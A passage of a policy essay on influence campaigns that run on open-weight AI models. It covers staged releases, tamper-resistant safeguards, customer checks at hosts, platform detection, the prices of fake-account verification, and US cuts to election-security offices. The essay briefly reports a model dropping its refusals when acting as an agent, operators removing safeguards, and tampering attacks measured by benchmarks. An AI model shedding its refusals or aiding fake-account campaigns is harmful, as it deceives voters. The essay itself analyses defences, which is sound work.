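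Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the main evidence is in Anthropic's customer records. The support of three US agencies makes the general accusation more credible, though they may have relied partly on what American companies told them. The accusation, even if entirely true, concerns how Chinese companies obtained their models' abilities, not whether publishing the weights helps propagandists. A Chinese laboratory that had never used Claude could publish a model just as useful for running fake accounts.

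David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that companies' technical defences might make immediate government action on open models less necessary. Anthropic's measures against copying could therefore reduce pressure to restrict open-weight models without reducing the risk of influence operations.

### Who gains from each position

Anthropic and OpenAI warn about Chinese open-weight models and also lose customers to them. Both companies make their money mainly from closed models, so restrictions on a cheap competitor would help them. Their interests differ somewhat, since OpenAI also publishes the open-weight gpt-oss models, and Anthropic's defences against copying cost it API revenue. But in their reports, both companies present their own monitoring as a protection against influence operations, and they can't monitor self-hosted models.

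Nvidia has the opposite interest. It sells chips, and every company that runs its own model needs them, so supporting open models helps Nvidia's main business even if it earns nothing from the models themselves. Startups in the Little Tech Association want cheap models to build on. Chinese developers can use openness to gain users abroad whom they might not win with a closed product.

Politicians and officials have interests too. The chairmen of the House committees had been investigating Chinese models for months and had good reason to look for dangers. The unnamed US officials in the newspaper's story worked for a government that had spent the summer considering restrictions on these models. There is no evidence that this affected what they told reporters, but readers can't judge whether it did without knowing who they are.

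## What could reach a campaign whose model nobody monitors?

Restricting future releases wouldn't affect the models in these campaigns, because people already have copies. Other measures could apply when a developer prepares a release, when an operator rents a computer, when fake accounts appear on a platform, or when a government identifies the people responsible.

### Before the weights are published

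Developers can test a model for misuse before they publish it. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They list large-scale persuasion and manipulation, hacking, and biological threats among the areas that need "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes. They also use "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger protection. Developers lose most of their control over an open-weight model when they release it, so Z.ai and Concordia AI want tests to trigger these warnings sooner for open-weight models than for closed ones.

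A useful test for influence operations would examine how a model behaves as an agent, perhaps by having it run fake accounts on a simulated social network. In CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 stopped refusing once it worked as an agent. A developer that found the same problem with fake accounts could train its model to refuse more often. That training might have affected IntelEye, if it used an unmodified DeepSeek model, but not operators who turned the safeguards off.

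In a staged release, the developer first offers partial access, for example through an API, and publishes the weights later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer can meanwhile watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or its plans. Until it publishes the weights, it can also withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did with a flawed update to its closed GPT-4o model in April 2025. Staging would be practical for DeepSeek, which already sells API access, but it would only have delayed the operators, who could have used an older model while they waited.

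Safeguards that survive modification would be more useful, because they would still work on an operator's own computer. Researchers have had some success keeping dangerous technical knowledge out of models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering the training data made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best methods applied after training. Putting that knowledge back could take expert help and tens of thousands of dollars' worth of training material, but propaganda requires no such specialist material.

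A tendency to refuse is also harder to protect than a gap in knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering training data can produce durable safeguards for whole fields of science, but not for simpler tendencies such as refusal. They think enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make that training burdensome. Their caution is more convincing because Casper and O'Brien also led the research on filtered data.

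Defences have been difficult to compare because each research team chose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common test and reports results for 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of attack. CFG calls built-in safeguards for open-weight models "early-stage and technically demanding". Even a good safeguard might deter only a small company, since the governments of Iran and China could pay to remove it.

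Labels on AI-generated content have a similar weakness. An API provider can add a hidden marker to everything its model produces, but whoever runs an open-weight model can leave the marker out.

### At the host

Governments could require companies that rent out computers or run open-weight models for others to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. These companies would also keep records and close an account if a platform or the police reported it. Casper and colleagues mention these "know-your-customer" checks but leave them aside because they study only technical safeguards. No public evidence shows how often such checks have stopped an influence operation.

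The closest American measure is November's rule requiring some overseas data centers to identify their end users. But an influence operation needs so little computing power that it would look like any other small customer.

A host that checks a customer's identity still doesn't learn what the customer is doing. IntelEye is a real company and could have passed such a check honestly. A Chinese cloud company might have seen no reason to turn away a Chinese state agency. No check at a hosting company could have affected an Iranian operator who ran a model on their own hardware.

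Host checks would have had the best chance of catching the other Israeli company, if it was behind the Israeli network that Meta removed, because that network used an AI platform's API. If Meta shared details of the fake accounts, the platform could search its records for the customer who had requested the comments.

### At the platform

A fake Instagram account has to be on Instagram, so every campaign that relies on fake social media accounts must pass through a platform, whichever model it uses. (An operation that plants newspaper articles under false names has to get past an editor instead.)

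Platforms look for coordination because a single fake account can seem like a real person. If a group of accounts acts together and has links to a known operation, platforms can remove the whole group. Meta caught an earlier Iranian network like this in late 2025, according to The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026). The accounts used personas such as a political scientist and a satirical cartoonist, with detailed life stories and AI-generated photos. They built relationships with American users before introducing political messages. Meta removed about 300 accounts and pages. The Instagram personas had about 41,000 followers but very little engagement from real users.

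Neither of Meta's clues depended on which model the operators used, so self-hosting wouldn't have hidden them. The same kind of detection could have reached all four campaigns the newspaper reported. It probably did reach the Iranian one, and social media companies also noticed IntelEye's accounts. No platform has announced a takedown that matches the Chinese campaign.

### The market in fake accounts

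Platforms also try to stop fake accounts at sign-up, usually by texting a code to a phone number. Sellers with large stocks of phone numbers, known as SIM farms, offer to pass this check for customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study led by Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek of Cambridge, introduced a daily index of these sellers' prices for 197 countries and over 500 platforms. The researchers identified 17 sellers and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. They calculate the index from four of the ten at a time and keep the other six in reserve.

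The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The last column applies them to 10,000 verifications, the number of accounts IntelEye says it bought. Finished accounts like IntelEye's may have cost more.

| Country | One verification | 10,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
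| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |

Worldwide, a verification cost an average of 10 cents for X or Instagram and 11 cents for TikTok. These prices understate the cost of a working account, because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. At a 21% success rate, a 26-cent verification costs about $1.24 per success.

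The researchers also tracked prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where other users can see which country an account's phone number comes from. They found no link between prices and elections for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily post about another country's election. The researchers attribute the increases to demand from influence operations. That is plausible, but the index doesn't identify the buyers, who could include local parties or scammers.

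Governments can make fake accounts more expensive. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to outlaw SIM farms. Russia has banned people from registering accounts for others. By September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian verifications but still sold those for other countries, so one country's rule may mostly move the trade elsewhere. Photo ID rules also burden dissidents and others with good reasons to stay anonymous.

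Higher prices matter more when platforms also remove accounts quickly. Suppose an operator keeps *N* accounts running for *T* days, each account lasts an average of *L* days, and a replacement costs *p*. The total cost of replacements is about

*N* × *T* × *p* / *L*

Keeping 1,000 accounts running for 180 days costs $600 in replacements if accounts last 30 days on average and cost 10 cents each. If the platform removes accounts after 3 days, replacements cost $6,000. If each replacement also costs as much as a Japanese verification, the total is about $296,000. Each removal also takes away the account's followers, which are harder for an operator to replace.

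Only about 1,000 of IntelEye's 10,000 accounts worked, possibly because of such defences, though the seller may have supplied bad accounts. The price of verification wouldn't have mattered to the Iranian campaign if it was the network of 35 accounts that Meta removed, since 35 verifications cost $9.10 at the average American price. Losing accounts with nearly 80,000 followers did hurt that campaign.

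### What weakens platform detection

Agents can avoid the repetition that exposed older bot farms. The Regulatory Review cites a study in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in which AI-generated election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of the cases tested. Filters that look for machine-written text are therefore becoming less reliable.

Coordination is harder to disguise, because the accounts in a campaign have to serve the same purpose. But real activists also share slogans, reply to the same politicians and post at the same time when news breaks. The more agents behave like people, the more a platform risks removing a real protest group along with the fake accounts.

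Outside researchers could catch some of these mistakes, but they have less data than they used to. Twitter ended free access to its API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking how posts spread, in 2024. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risk of manipulation every year and to give vetted researchers access to data. The Regulatory Review points out that no American law requires such access. In October 2025 members of Congress had to write to the platforms to ask how common bots were.

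Platforms also find the same operation at different times. The Iranian network that posed as a political scientist and a cartoonist started on X in 2024 and spread to Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025. Meta found it there within months. This is one case, and there is no public data comparing how quickly the companies act. But Meta can only remove accounts from its own services, so an operator who loses Instagram accounts can keep posting wherever enforcement is weakest.

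### Indictments, sanctions and rules for influence firms

A government can also go after the people or companies behind a campaign. In July 2024 the US Justice Department disrupted a Kremlin-backed network of AI personas on X, including the invented Americans "Sue Williamson" and "Ricardo Abbott". That year Iranian hackers sent material stolen from Donald Trump's campaign to news organisations and to people associated with Joe Biden's. The Justice Department indicted those responsible and the Treasury imposed sanctions on them, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York. The center adds that Chinese actors haven't faced charges for election influence.

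An indictment names the accused and makes it risky for them to travel, but Iran won't hand them over. The Iranian case also involved hacking, which is easier to prosecute than posting memes under a false name. Iranian influence campaigns continued in 2026 despite the indictments and sanctions, though there might have been more campaigns without them.

Companies have more to lose, because they need banks and customers. The United States blacklisted NSO Group in 2021, and former NSO employees founded IntelEye two years later, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*. Punishing a company doesn't prevent its former employees from starting another. No government has announced sanctions or charges over any of the four campaigns the newspaper reported.

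American law also has gaps. Federal election regulators have authority over candidates and their agents, but not over a private company that runs AI personas from abroad. The Justice Department has relied case by case on laws about economic emergencies, money laundering and foreign agents. California and some other states require automated accounts to identify themselves, but The Regulatory Review reports that the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, including these. A new federal law would have to target foreign deception without restricting anonymous political speech by Americans, which the First Amendment protects.

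Israel could regulate its own companies more directly. Its defence ministry already licenses exports of spyware such as Pegasus, and a similar licence for influence services could cover a company that runs fake accounts in France or New York. An export licence wouldn't have covered IntelEye's campaign, which was aimed at Israelis, so Israeli election law would have to deal with that.

### The offices that issued warnings

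Governments can also tell the public who is behind a campaign. Before the 2024 election, the US Foreign Malign Influence Center posted regular notices about foreign tactics. One notice was about a viral video that seemed to show people destroying mail-in ballots in Pennsylvania. The center identified the video as Russian, which helped politicians of both parties debunk it quickly, according to Just Security's *What Just Happened?*.

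The Trump administration then cut the center and several related offices, as the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) describes.

| Office | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the Director of National Intelligence | Coordinated spy agencies' work on foreign influence | Scaled back after an announcement in August 2025, with many duties moved elsewhere |
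| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated foreign deception and shared information with states and social media companies | Closed early in the second Trump administration |
| CISA, the cybersecurity agency | Helped protect elections and monitored foreign disinformation about them | Lost about a third of its workforce, reportedly including over a dozen people who monitored disinformation |
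| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Coordinated responses to Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda | Closed |

The intelligence director's office defended the cuts by arguing that the old structure for coordinating with social media companies raised constitutional concerns, according to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026). In ProPublica's *8 things you should know about Trump's effort* (2026), a Homeland Security spokesperson also defends them, accusing CISA of "electioneering". According to Just Security, however, the influence center never recommended censoring anyone and also publicised Iran's efforts against Trump.

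The government could have limited its contacts with platforms and kept the public notices. It is reasonable to worry about officials who press companies to delete legal speech, but publishing a notice doesn't involve asking anyone to delete anything.

### Before the 2026 midterms

The National Intelligence Council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center took over many of the influence center's duties. By May 2026 two of their officials, Dave Mastro and James Cangialosi, were jointly leading the intelligence agencies' work on election threats. The NSA also named an election lead, CNN reported. The intelligence director's office said its briefings were on par with those in earlier election years. But Nextgov notes that the 2026 public assessment of worldwide threats was the first in nearly a decade that didn't describe foreign threats to US elections.

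Federal contact with the states was weaker. The administration had ended federal funding for a center that gave election offices cybersecurity tools. Michigan's secretary of state, Jocelyn Benson, says in OPB's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026) that states had to rebuild their own networks against foreign interference. CISA held one of its first broad calls with state officials only 85 days before the vote, Landers reports in *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*.

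Some state officials no longer trusted the federal agencies. The FBI sent them a routine offer of help a week after searching an election office in Fulton County, Georgia, and seizing ballots from 2020. Lyngaas and Perez report in *States' mistrust of Trump's fraud crusade could hinder fight against foreign influence* that some federal officials feared this distrust would help foreign adversaries.

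The intelligence agencies were still finding influence campaigns. They helped trace the four that the newspaper reported. In October they also gave Congress a classified assessment of efforts by Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, according to Matishak (2026) in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*. But it had become harder to pass on what they found. A CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) called the channels for warning election officials the weakest since 2016. CISA had run a war room and briefed reporters every few hours in 2024, but it planned to be largely absent on Election Day in 2026, according to a New York Times story quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

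The public also heard less from US intelligence agencies, which had published versions of their assessments of the 2020 and 2022 elections. Their assessment of the 2024 election, completed in 2025, became known through anonymous sources cited in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026). Officials who weren't authorised to speak publicly were also the source for the newspaper's report of the four campaigns.

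An official notice could have given account names and dates, so that followers of the fake accounts would know they were fake and researchers could look for related ones. It could also have revealed how the agencies found the campaign, or drawn more attention to a crude operation than it deserved. Some foreign campaigns try to make voters doubt an election by promoting false claims of interference, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) explains. A vague or exaggerated official warning could also make voters doubt an election.

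Companies and independent researchers have filled part of the gap. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) relies on their threat reports to describe how foreign tactics are changing. Alethea, for example, followed Chinese state media and pro-Iranian influencers during New York's 2025 mayoral race, according to CNN (2026). But researchers outside government don't have its intelligence. None has publicly matched any accounts to the Chinese campaign that officials described, so people who read the campaign's posts still have no way to know where they came from.
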